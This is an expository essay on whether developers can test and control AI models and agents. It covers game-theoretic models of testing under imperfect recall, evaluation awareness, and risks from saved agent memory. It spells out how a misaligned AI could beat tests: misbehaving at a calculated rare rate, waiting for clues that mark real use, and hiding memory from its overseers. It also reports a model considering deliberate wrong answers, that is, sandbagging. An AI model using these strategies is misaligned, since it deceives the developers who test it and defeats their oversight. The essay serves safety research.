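A better reply to the argument from a single attempt appears in the LessWrong discussion of *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*. One alignment researcher objects that developers will not promote Bob from mock dictator to real dictator overnight. Many generations of Bob will each get somewhat more responsibility than the last, starting with the work of an intern, then of a senior employee, then perhaps of a real mayor. The disaster would come as a surprise only if every generation hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expects to see progressively larger failures, and thinks that if people lose control, they will have had many chances to prevent it and missed them all.

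The researcher adds that a surprise would require some model $M_n$ in a series $M_1, M_2, \ldots$ to pursue hidden goals, care only about taking over the world, and identify so closely with later models that it was content to wait for $M_{n+k}$ to act.

Others in the discussion think this is less far-fetched than it sounds. One suggests that if all scheming AIs were perfectly allied, so that none minded which of them took over, waiting would be the better plan. Another points out that a model might briefly conclude that it can't win yet and drop the subject, so a monitor would have only one short thought to catch. This weakens the claim about perfect hiding, because a model that hasn't tried anything has very little to hide. Undetected failures may also remain after developers fix every failure they can see.

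Another participant in the discussion counters that critics of control have to show that a difference between two situations matters, not just that it exists, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The difference plausibly does matter for a model that could succeed at taking over, because a real chance of success would give a misaligned model a reason to act that it didn't have before. But models could also act early, out of carelessness or because they expect better models to replace them, and developers would learn from that. A Lawfare review of the book likewise treats what happens before the first superhuman AI as an open question.

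If the warnings don't come, stopping the model may not help. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the same supplement, predicts that a capable AI will conceal its plans until it has a copy running elsewhere, perhaps a smaller one on stolen computers. If the developer then halted its own machines and reset every context on them, the copy would keep running.

### Harm without memory or escape

A stateless model could also do harm without copying itself anywhere. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that can talk to only one person, Alice, who hopes to get miraculous new technology from it. To build the technology, Alice has to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can act in the world through her. It doesn't have to talk her into anything she would object to, because she wants to build what it designed.

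In the drug project, a slow poison would have had to get past a screening model, the chemists and the laboratory's safety tests. These checks work if the people who designed the tests understand roughly as much as the system that designed the molecule. A far more capable system might propose a drug that cures the disease but also does damage through an undiscovered mechanism that nobody would test for. Even if the run that produced the molecule had ended years earlier and its context was gone, the plan would continue without any model retaining it, because a factory would be making the pills.

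Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI which can't affect the world is safe but useless, and that it stops being safe as soon as people use it. This is too strong, because some answers are easy to check even if nobody could have found them. For example, a computer can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about AIs that only answer questions, is more moderate. It warns of traps, manipulation and growing dependence, but calls such AIs "strictly safer" than general ones and looks for further precautions.

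The argument is more convincing for work that people can't check for themselves. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 OpenAI statement that "humans won’t be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Keeping the model stateless doesn't help the supervisor understand its answer. Some researchers think these controls may be enough for AIs near human level but not for AIs far above it.

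### Five disputed questions

The disagreement between people who expect the advantage to last and people who expect it to run out comes down largely to five questions:

1. Can a developer test a model that has no memory without the model recognising the test?
2. Can a developer still give an agent a clean start once it has saved notes, permissions and other state from earlier work?
3. Do tests and limits still hold when a model's weights go on changing after release?
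4. Can developers limit what their agents do, and reliably stop them?
5. What do these controls cost, and do developers use them when competitors might not?

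## Whether a model without memory can be tested without knowing it

Running a stateless model on the same input many times can expose rare behaviour, but the rarer the behaviour, the more runs it takes. For a 95% chance of seeing an action that has probability $p$ on each run, the developer needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

runs. That is about 30,000 runs for something that happens once in 10,000, and about 3 million for something that happens once in a million. The most popular models answer billions of requests a day, so one-in-a-million behaviour would turn up thousands of times a day in use, even though a test of ordinary size would almost certainly miss it.

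### Forecasting what a small test would miss

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such behaviour from a test too small to show it. Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a bad output. The developer can measure this probability by sampling the same prompt many times or, if the bad output is a known sentence, by reading the sentence's probability straight from the model. Most of the risk comes from the worst few prompts, so the method takes the ten highest probabilities in the test and extrapolates to the highest one that a much larger set of prompts would contain. If $Q(n)$ is the highest probability to expect among $n$ prompts, the method assumes that

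$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and fits the constants $C$ and $k$ to the test.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in 10^6 tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. The developer would then have good reason to expect harmful answers without having seen one.

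To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and ran them on Claude models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and underestimated it, the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time.

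A second experiment is more relevant to misaligned models. The team wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They asked it two-option questions in which one answer meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying its own weights elsewhere. On average, the forecast of the highest probability of such an answer was off by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the harder cases, where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the likelier one, it was off by 0.14, compared with 0.18 for a simpler method. The improvement is modest, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's quiz answers may not predict what it does with real tools.

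They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and their test prompts were always of the same kind as the later ones. They suggest that a developer could ensure this similarity by building tests from past usage. But if a model can tell tests from real use and acts differently in each, a small test doesn't sample its behaviour in real use.

### Passing because it is a test

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that wants to know whether its coding assistant will plant security holes. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned one would write insecure code 1% of the time. It runs 1,000 tests and finds no insecure code. A misaligned assistant would pass all 1,000 tests with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so the probability that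 the assistant is misaligned falls from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it relies on insecure code appearing at the same rate everywhere, as a fault in a machine part would. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, recognised an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode until the test was over. This kind of behaviour can happen without anyone intending it. Kovařík and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers tried to breed digital organisms that replicated slowly, but checked the replication rate only in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the other episodes.

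The cars could detect a test from its conditions, without any record of earlier tests. So a developer who wants a test to go undetected has to make it look like real work as well as keep the model stateless.

### A game with tests

Suppose the developer manages both. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) work out what a misaligned AI would then do if it reasoned perfectly about its situation. In their game, a developer has a task for an AI, which can act well or badly. In real use, the developer gains $G$ from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one. An aligned AI has the same payoffs as the developer. A misaligned AI gains $R$ by acting badly and loses 1 by acting well, so it would rather not be deployed than act well. Actions in tests don't affect anyone's payoff, and everybody gets zero if the developer never deploys the AI. The developer can't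 see which kind of AI it has, punish it or remove the bad option.

Before deciding, the developer runs $N$ tests that look exactly like the real task. Every run starts from the same state, because the developer either runs copies side by side or resets the AI, as Pope said researchers can. The AI may know the whole procedure, including $N$, but it doesn't know which run it is in. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. Since every run looks the same to the AI, it has to act well with the same probability $p$ in each one.

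The simplest rule for the developer is to deploy only if the AI passes every test. A misaligned AI then expects

$$U(p) = p^N\,[R(1-p)-p]$$

where $p^N$ is its chance of reaching real use and the bracket is what it expects to get there. If it always acts well, it gets through and then has to do the job it dislikes. If it always acts badly, it never gets through. The best choice lies in between, where the derivative is zero:

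$$NR\,p^{N-1}-(N+1)(R+1)\,p^N = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}$$

The formula gives these results:

| Gain from acting badly ($R$) | Tests ($N$) | Probability of acting well in each run | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45% | 0.04% |
| 9 | 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 9 | 100 | 89% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 99.8% | 14% |
| 999 | 10,500 | 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 |

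If the developer starts with even odds that the AI is misaligned and $R$ is 9, ten passes reduce that probability to about 12%, and a hundred reduce it to about one in 100,000. The misaligned AI knows that it is probably in a test but still sometimes acts badly, because it would gain nothing from passing if it always behaved well.

The last two rows are less reassuring, because the number of tests has to grow roughly in proportion to $R$, which compares what the AI gains by acting badly with what it loses by doing the job well once. An AI that hoped to take over the world and found ordinary work only slightly tiresome would have an enormous $R$. Tests would still catch it eventually, but that might take many millions of them.

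### Catching the AI or keeping it in line

Chen and colleagues separate two benefits of testing. Screening exposes a misaligned AI before the developer deploys it. Disciplining leads a misaligned AI that passes the tests to still act well some of the time, because it can't tell that the tests are over. With $R = 9$ and a hundred tests, a misaligned AI that passed them would act well with probability 89%.

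Whether the developer should want such an AI depends on the stakes. Deploying an AI that acts well with probability $p$ is worth $pG-(1-p)$ to the developer, which is positive only if $p$ is above $1/(G+1)$. The misaligned AI, for its part, will never choose a $p$ above $R/(R+1)$, because real use would then be worth less than nothing to it. There is a range that suits both only if

$$\frac{R}{R+1} > \frac{1}{G+1}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad R > \frac{1}{G}$$

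When $R \le 1/G$, the best the developer can hope for is to screen out every misaligned AI.

Suppose again that $R = 9$. If a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good, then $G = 1$ and the developer benefits from any AI that acts well more than half the time. The developer can announce that it will deploy any AI that passes slightly less than 90% of a long series of tests. A misaligned AI will then aim to pass just over that share and will act well about 90% of the time in real use. But if a bad action does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, $G$ is 0.1 and the developer needs the AI to act well at least 91% of the time, which this AI will never do. If a bad action could end in catastrophe, $G$ is close to zero, so only screening is useful unless $R$ is correspondingly enormous.

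The bargain at 90% also depends on the developer keeping to its announced rule. Once the AI behaves well enough to be worth deploying, the developer is tempted to deploy it regardless of the test results, and the AI then has no reason to behave well. Screening avoids this problem because, after enough passes, the developer is confident in the AI and wants to follow the rule.

All this assumes an AI that prefers not working to working properly. An AI that slightly enjoys the job, gaining 1 from acting well and 9 from acting badly, will act well every time once there are eight or more tests. The developer gets good work from it but learns nothing about its aims. If the AI could later tell real work from tests, it would lose its reason to act well.

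### What memory changes

If a misaligned AI can remember its earlier runs and the developer always gives ten tests, the AI will act well ten times and badly the eleventh, so the tests are useless.

The developer can make the number of tests unpredictable instead. Suppose the developer picks a number from 0 to 99 at random, runs that many tests, and deploys the AI if it passes them all. Each of the hundred possible runs is equally likely to be the real one, and if the AI waits to act badly, it may already have done the real job properly by then. Its best plan is to act badly on the first run, which is a test 99 times out of 100. Chen and colleagues show that with enough tests, a developer can do as well this way as with an AI without memory.

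The difficulty is that in the hundredth case the developer has to deploy an AI it hasn't tested at all. A developer worried enough to run tests would want to run at least one, and the AI can work that out. At the last run on which the developer might deploy it, a misaligned AI knows that the task is real and acts badly. The developer can foresee this, and the earlier passes don't reassure it because a misaligned AI would have passed too. So the developer won't deploy at that run unless it would have been willing to deploy with no tests. The previous run then becomes the last possible one, and the same reasoning rules out each run back to the first. Unless it can commit itself in advance, the developer gains nothing in this game from testing an AI with memory.

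A company could perhaps bind itself with an automatic release process that nobody can interrupt. But the process would sometimes have to release an untested model, and few companies or regulators would agree to that. A developer with a stateless AI doesn't need to make such a commitment. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that a clean start gives a developer leverage, and the developer may lose much of that leverage if its agents keep notes from one task to the next.

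### Clues that a task is real

Tests are hard to disguise perfectly. Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that gets imperfect clues about whether it is being tested or in real use. They find that screening still works with enough tests, provided that every clue the AI might see in real use also appears in tests with some minimum probability, so that no clue reveals real use for certain.

Their formulas show how much imperfect clues help the AI. Suppose $R = 9$ and each run carries a sign reading "test" or "real" that is right 90% of the time. The AI's best plan is to behave well whenever the sign reads "test" and sometimes misbehave when it reads "real". It then passes 100 tests about 12% of the time, compared with once in 100,000 without clues. With 1,000 tests, its chance falls to about one in 190,000. A sign that is 90% reliable therefore makes the developer run roughly ten times as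 many tests, which is inconvenient but may be practical if the developer can copy the model freely.

A clue that never appears in tests is much worse. Suppose a fraction $q$ of real tasks carry one. The AI can act well in every other run, tests included, and wait for the clue. This plan pays if $qR-(1-q)$ is at least zero, which means that

$$q \ge \frac{1}{R+1}$$

With $R = 9$, the AI must be able to recognise one real task in ten with certainty. With $R = 999$, recognising one in a thousand is enough, and no number of tests will then reliably catch it. So an AI with a great deal to gain needs to be sure only occasionally that a task is real. Watching a billion stock trades, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI doing, would make it sure.

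A model without memory has fewer places to find a clue that it is being tested when the task is short. If the developer replays a real customer's request with the same instructions, files and date, the context can be identical to the original, so the model cannot use it to distinguish the two. This works well for a single call, but for an agent it works only until the first tool request that differs from the recording. After that, the developer has to invent the results. A replay also contains only opportunities to misbehave that have already come up, so the developer still has to invent the rare one that a misaligned model might be waiting for.

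Models recognize tests mainly when the scenarios are invented. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. It mentioned this unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%, so a developer who looked only for such remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling. The percentages can't be used directly in the formulas above, because how often a model mistakes real work for a test matters as much as how often it correctly identifies one. A model that often makes this mistake will often behave well in real work too.

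A model with no memory of other tests can sometimes suspect from the prompt alone that it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce such a case, in which Claude 3.7 had read that a high score on biology questions would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers on purpose, but then considered that this might be a test of whether it would cheat, and answered correctly.

### Forgetting can help the one who forgets

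It may seem obvious that an AI would be better off with a memory. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much better off with a ratio:

$$\text{value of recall} = \frac{\text{the player's payoff with perfect memory}}{\text{the player's payoff without it}}$$

For a player who has no opponent and plays as well as possible, the ratio of the score with memory to the score without it is never below 1, because the player can always ignore what it remembers. The ratio can be huge. In one example, the player has to press the left button $n/2$ times and then the right button $n/2$ times, and any mistake ends the game with nothing. This is trivial with memory. Without it, the player can't do better than pressing at random, which succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, or about one in a thousand for ten presses. Resetting a model would damage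 a secret plan or an honest project with many steps in much the same way, unless someone wrote the number of the current step into the context.

With two players, memory can make both worse off. Suppose Alice is considering an investment bot called Bobble and starts with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it behaves, it gets her money and can either invest it for both of them or steal it. A Bobble that can't remember whether the trial is over behaves in both stages, because cheating would probably get it caught in the trial. Alice can foresee this, so she trusts it and they both profit. A Bobble with memory will behave in the trial and steal the money afterwards. Alice can foresee this too, so she walks away and both end up with much less. Berker and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large for both players.

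The same thing happens in the testing game. With $R = 9$ and ten tests, a misaligned AI without memory expects a payoff of about 0.11. If it had a memory the developer didn't know about, it would pass all ten tests and collect 9, so the value of recall would be about 80. If the developer did know, it might refuse to deploy the AI, and the payoff would be zero. The AI benefits from a memory that the developer doesn't know about, so a developer that relies on clean starts has to be sure that nothing survives them, including files that an earlier run left on disk.

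An outsider may want the same assurance, but Alice can't inspect Bobble's servers. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study players who gain by proving that they will forget something. In one example, a buyer wants to inspect a secret before paying for it, but the seller fears that the buyer will read it and leave without paying. An AI could read the secret for the buyer and forget it if there is no sale. Schlegel and Sun propose enforcing this with processors that run a program in a sealed area and give outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program is running. They also note that researchers have broken into such areas by observing a chip's timing and memory use, so the proof depends on the hardware being secure.

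### What a forgetful AI should believe

An AI in the testing game has to judge how likely the present run is to be real. Philosophers have argued for decades about a simpler version of this question, the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and researchers toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

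One answer is a third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads. The other is a half, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new by waking. She knows how the experiment works but not where she is in it, so philosophers call this a problem of self-locating belief.

The two answers also differ in the testing game. With $R = 9$ and ten tests, a misaligned AI goes through 4.9 runs on average before the sequence ends, and on average 0.13 of them are real. Counting runs, which gives Beauty a third, makes the probability that the present run is real $0.13/4.9$, or about 2.7%. Under the other rule, the AI has a 13% chance of ever reaching real use, and each of the eleven runs in a sequence that does so is equally likely to be the present one, so the probability is about 1.2%.

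A developer's tests needn't depend on which side the AI takes, because the AI also needs a rule for choosing, and the differences can cancel. Suppose the AI counts runs and follows causal decision theory, which assumes that its choice affects only the present run. If the run is real, acting badly is worth 10 more than acting well, and at a probability of 2.7% the expected gain is 0.27. If the run is a test, acting badly loses the AI's chance of getting through, and the expected loss is also 0.27. The AI therefore has no reason to depart from the $p$ it would have chosen before the game began. Evidential decision theory treats the present choice as evidence about what the AI does in every identical run, and combining it with the 1.2% rule leads to the same $p$.

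Other pairings can give an AI reason to abandon its plan halfway through. Chen and colleagues assume that a capable AI would avoid these pairings, but add that a developer might be able to build one that doesn't. It is unclear how a developer would do that with a language model, because its habits of reasoning come from training and it may not follow any one of these rules consistently.

Copying a model raises the same question as erasing its memory. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine two AIs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Before choosing, they watch a simulation of themselves playing. A single simulation doesn't help, because an AI that has watched it knows it is real and can safely defect. So the simulated AIs have to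 watch simulations too, with a small chance at each level, say 1%, that no simulation runs and they must choose immediately. Watching a simulation then no longer proves that an AI is real. Each AI has to allow for the possibility that it is being watched from the level above, and the two can sustain cooperation as if they expected to play each other repeatedly. As in Chen and colleagues' game, the arrangement fails if an AI sees something that only the real one could see.

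### One bad act in a million uses

In Chen and colleagues' game, the AI acts only once after the developer deploys it, whereas a real model may handle a million requests or more. If the gains and losses add up over those requests, the AI's best choice of $p$ doesn't change. But a misaligned AI might need only one success, such as copying itself to an outside computer, and might not mind doing good work until then.

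Suppose it faces $N$ tests and then $M$ real uses, and wants to act badly at least once in real use without failing a test. It succeeds with probability $p^N(1-p^M)$, which is highest when

$$p^M = \frac{N}{N+M}$$

With 1,000 tests and a million uses, the AI acts badly in about seven of every million runs. It has a 99.3% chance of passing every test and then a 99.9% chance of acting badly at least once in real use. It needs no memory, no clues and no skill at spotting tests, but it does need there to be far fewer tests than uses. This is the same problem as with other rare behaviour, except that here the AI has chosen the rate. If the developer ran as many tests as there were later uses, the AI's chance of passing every test and then acting badly would fall to 25%. With ten times as many tests as uses, it would fall to about 3.5%, but the tests would take ten times as much computing as the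 real work.

The developer can partly get around this because it holds the weights. If it knows what the bad output looks like, it can compute that output's probability directly instead of waiting for it to appear, as Jones and colleagues did with their known sentences. This is harder when the model reasons at length before it acts, because the probability of the action then depends on which line of reasoning the model samples. A model would also have to hold its own rate of misbehaviour at seven in a million, which current models may be unable to do, though it could get a similar effect by misbehaving only on requests with some rare feature.

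### From the game to real models

Chen and colleagues also assume that the developer can grade every test correctly. That is reasonable for a mathematical proof, but much less so for a business plan that takes a year to succeed or fail. They expect the most valuable tasks to be among the hardest to grade and to simulate. They also leave out retraining. If an AI expects the developer to replace it after a failed test with another AI that has similar goals, it loses less by failing, so the tests do less to constrain its behavior.

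Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, extend the game to several kinds of test and several rounds of real use. A language model might face tests of writing, coding and emotional support, and it might behave perfectly in the coding tests to get a chance to misbehave as a counsellor. The AI's best strategy is then too complicated to derive by hand, so they wrote programs to search for it. The largest game had about 4 million decision points, and their fastest method found a solution in seven minutes. No language model took part. The solutions describe what an ideal player would do, as do Chen and colleagues' proofs.

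Kovarik and colleagues say that their claims about their game apply only to an AI that behaves rationally, and language models may not. One model might misbehave in an obvious test out of carelessness, which would make testing easier than the theory predicts. Another might behave well in any situation that resembles the tests used in its training, without calculating anything.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's belief that it is being tested changes what it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that adding such thoughts to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who made similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. A more direct test of the theory would be to tell a model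 the rules of the testing game, vary the number of tests and the reward for acting badly, and see whether its rate of good behaviour follows $\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}$.

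## Whether saved memory ends the clean start

A reset makes it much easier to argue that an agent is safe. If nothing carries over between tasks, the agent begins its thousandth task in the same condition as its first, so the developer can judge each task alone. Ding and colleagues point out that the argument then needs only two conditions, that the current input is clean and that the agent has permission for its current tool calls, because nothing from an earlier task can mislead it.

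Memory adds something to check. Let $x$ be the input for a task and $y$ the agent's response. Without memory, the response follows a distribution $P(y \mid x)$ that the developer can estimate by sampling. With memory, it follows

$$P(y \mid x, m_k), \qquad m_{k+1} = f(m_k, x_k, y_k)$$

where $m_k$ is everything saved before task $k$, and $f$ stands for whatever the agent and its harness keep afterwards. A test on a fresh agent measures only the case where $m$ is empty. After a few hundred tasks, every customer's agent has a different $m$, and the developer may have tested none of them.

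This happens even if the weights never change. Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built the AgingBench benchmark for long-lived agents, attribute it to the agent compressing its history, searching a growing memory store, revising facts and going through routine maintenance. They complain that people still evaluate such agents as if they had just been switched on. Even *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark in which the environment changes while the agent works, ends each scenario after at most 200 steps.

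### What survives a task

Ding and colleagues count much more than notes as surviving state. Suppose a small company has an agent that buys its office supplies. After a few months, the agent might have all of this:

| What survives | In the purchasing agent | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | The type of toner the printer takes | The company replaces the printer |
| Learned procedures | Saved steps for placing an order | The agent reuses the steps for a riskier purchase |
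| Permissions | The manager's advance approval of small orders | The manager withdraws the approval |
| Credentials | A login for the supplier's site | The login works long after the company meant it to lapse |
| Commitments | A half-finished return of a broken chair | Somebody else has already returned the chair |
| Triggers | An instruction to reorder paper when stock falls below ten boxes | The office has closed |

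A wrong procedure is more dangerous than a wrong note, because the agent carries out the procedure but can weigh the note against other evidence. Ding and colleagues argue that a system should therefore have stricter requirements for reusing a procedure than for recalling a fact, but most systems store and retrieve both in the same way.

### One record from writing to rollback

Suppose the printer runs out of toner before a deadline, and the manager tells the agent to order some and not to ask about things like this. The agent saves a note: "The manager does not need to approve toner orders."

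A careful system would save more than the sentence. Ding and colleagues describe a complete record as

$$s = \langle v, a, c, m, p, r, k, \tau \rangle$$

where $v$ is the content, $a$ is who authorised it, $c$ is what it covers, $m$ is whether anyone may revise it, $p$ is where it came from, $r$ is a link to the decisions it influenced, $k$ is the kind of record and $\tau$ is the time. Most memory systems explicitly represent only $v$. A system could also check the note before letting it affect anything, but few have a separate step for this.

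A month later, the agent condenses its notes, and the sentence becomes "Routine office supplies are pre-approved." The permission now covers more than the manager intended, and the note no longer records its source. Ding and colleagues give a similar example, in which a preference for fast checkout gradually becomes permission to skip confirming a purchase. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call memory "silently authoritative" when an agent reuses something from a passing exchange as if it were established knowledge.

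In June, an employee asks for a standing desk. The agent searches its memory for the approval rules, finds the summary and spends $900 without asking anyone. The manager will have trouble finding out why unless the harness stored a link between the order and that line of the summary.

The manager eventually finds the original note and deletes it, but the summary is still there, and so is the agent's saved ordering procedure, which no longer includes an approval step. Instead of deleting the note, some memory systems lower its priority the longer it goes unused, and the right search can still bring it back.

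To undo the damage, somebody has to correct the summary and the procedure, find any other orders that relied on them, and return the desk. Restoring the agent's memory from a copy made in May would fix the summary and the procedure, but the restored agent would have no record of the desk and may order a second one if the employee's request is still open. Ding and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues (2026) on this failure, in which a restored agent words its request slightly differently, so the outside service treats it as new.

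Research on saved memory has concentrated on the early steps, writing and retrieval. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the steps each one deals with, and a work could count under several. They found 269 on retrieval and 200 on writing, but only 66 on forgetting and 27 on rollback. None of the 27 reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it takes. The 27 also mix three abilities: correcting a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished task, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment, which is the rarest. The corpus is not a census of the field, and it probably overstates the share of work on deletion, rollback and similar topics, because most of the search rounds looked specifically for them. The share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% to 46% between 2023 and 2026.

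One possible explanation is that nobody needs rollback, because most of what agents save is disposable and a wrong preference can be overwritten. Overwriting would have been enough for the toner note if the manager had caught it in May, but it doesn't help with the desk. A developer that can't trace the damage can still wipe the entire memory if the customer will accept the loss.

### Ordinary use can make an agent less safe

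An attacker who gets false material into an agent's memory can influence what the agent does much later. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether memory can also cause harm when nobody is attacking. Its hypothetical example is an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes about one diabetic patient and, months later, uses them in a reply to another. Every memory operation works as designed, but the accumulated history makes the wrong patient's details easy to find.

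The effect of saved memory is easy to measure badly. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on one Enron employee's mailbox, which held 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001. The agent's running total of unsafe replies climbed steadily, but so did the total for an agent without memory. Enron was approaching collapse at the time, so there was more email and more of it was sensitive. Without the memoryless agent for comparison, the effect of changes in the mail would have been mistaken for an effect of memory.

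Their main experiment therefore kept the test requests fixed and changed only the memory:

1. Reset the agent and build its memory from the first $\ell$ interactions in a stream.
2. Give it a fixed set of 40 test requests, without letting it save anything from them.
3. Give the same requests to the same model with no memory.
4. Repeat with a longer history, adding 200 interactions each time.

They counted a reply as a memory-induced violation only if an automated judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, called it unsafe and called the memoryless reply safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to something the agent had retrieved. With $U(x,\ell)$ equal to 1 for such a reply and 0 otherwise, the violation rate is

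$$q(\ell) = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{x} U(x,\ell)$$

The team tested eight memory designs in three settings: a medical practice with about 4,000 invented interactions and 13 overlapping storylines, a university registrar's office with about 4,000 more over six semesters, and real Enron mailboxes. Some designs kept only recent messages, while others searched the whole history, wrote summaries or arranged memories in a tree.

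The rate usually rose as the history grew. On the invented streams, it reached 30–50% for designs that search widely through old memories, but stayed around 10–20% for one that mostly uses recent messages. Designs that often retrieve summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieve the original text. The same pattern appeared on the Enron mailboxes at lower rates, about 5–15%.

The amount of stored content, more than the order of the interactions, seems to be the main cause of the increase. Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the history in blocks of 50 and then one interaction at a time. The upward trend persisted in both cases, although shuffling single interactions substantially lowered the rate for the tree-shaped memory. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by watching for a few bad sequences.

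### How far to trust the numbers

The stress test used only requests on which at least one memory design had already failed in a pilot run, so these percentages don't estimate how often a real office assistant goes wrong. If one ordinary request in 100 were that difficult, a 40% failure rate on difficult requests would mean about 0.4% overall, ignoring failures on easier ones. Al-Tawaha and colleagues report that a random sample of harmless requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

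The judge also raised many false alarms. It flagged 161 of 855 pairs of replies as memory-induced violations, but a person who checked the pairs confirmed only 81. The reported rates are therefore upper bounds, as the paper acknowledges. The paper argues that the judge's mistakes don't depend on the length of the history, so they can't have created the trend. The audit gives some reason to doubt this, because among replies that the person considered safe, the judge wrongly flagged 17% when the agent had memory and 5% when it didn't. If having memory causes false alarms, having more memory might cause more false alarms.

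The person's own labels still show that memory made these agents less safe. In the audited pairs, the person marked 177 replies with memory as unsafe, compared with 83 without. It is harder to say how steeply the risk grows.

A second experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, platforms whose agents can access a user's files, command line and credentials and store their memory in plain text files. The researchers planted unique fake credentials and searched each agent's replies, files and tool records for them, so they didn't need a judge. They gave each agent 20 ordinary developer tasks, such as running a health check the agent had described in an earlier note. Before each task, they added 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless conversation to its memory.

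Agents exposed credentials more often as this padding grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw. With only 20 tasks, those rates represent two failures and six, so the individual rates are imprecise, but an increase in all seven combinations is harder to dismiss. No agent ever pointed out that it was doing something unsafe.

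The padding had nothing to do with the task, so its length may have made these agents careless. An equally long input within a single task might have the same effect. Either way, starting with a short context would help.

### Predicting trouble before the agent replies

A memory can't affect a reply until the harness puts it in the context, so the harness could check it first. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a detector that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved memories, and considers how old the memories are and how closely they match. If the detector predicts a violation, the harness can remove the suspicious items, run the model without any memory, or send the request for verification.

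The detector caught 97.0% of the violations on the medical stream and 98.4% on the registrar's, but it also raised many false alarms. The reported scores imply that only about half of its warnings were correct on the medical stream, and about two in five on the registrar's. A warning counted as correct if it agreed with the automated judge, which was itself wrong about half of the violations it attributed to memory. The detector would still be useful if a false alarm only meant running one request without memory.

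It looks for accidental mix-ups, such as one patient's details appearing in a reply to another. A misaligned agent's plan might not contain such a mismatch, because an agent handling a supplier should retrieve notes about that supplier's invoices.

### Testing a copy of the agent

The experiment's test requests left no trace in the agent's memory. A developer can use the same design to test a working agent at any time by copying its memory, running thousands of tests on the copy and then deleting it. The agent then returns to work with no record of the tests.

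In the testing game, a misaligned AI with memory could count the tests and wait for them to end. If every test starts from the same saved copy, the AI can't count them, however much else it remembers. This recovers much of what the developer seemed to lose when the AI had memory, so saved memory does not end the clean start by itself. The starting point is now an agent with a history rather than an empty one, but the developer can return to it as often as it likes.

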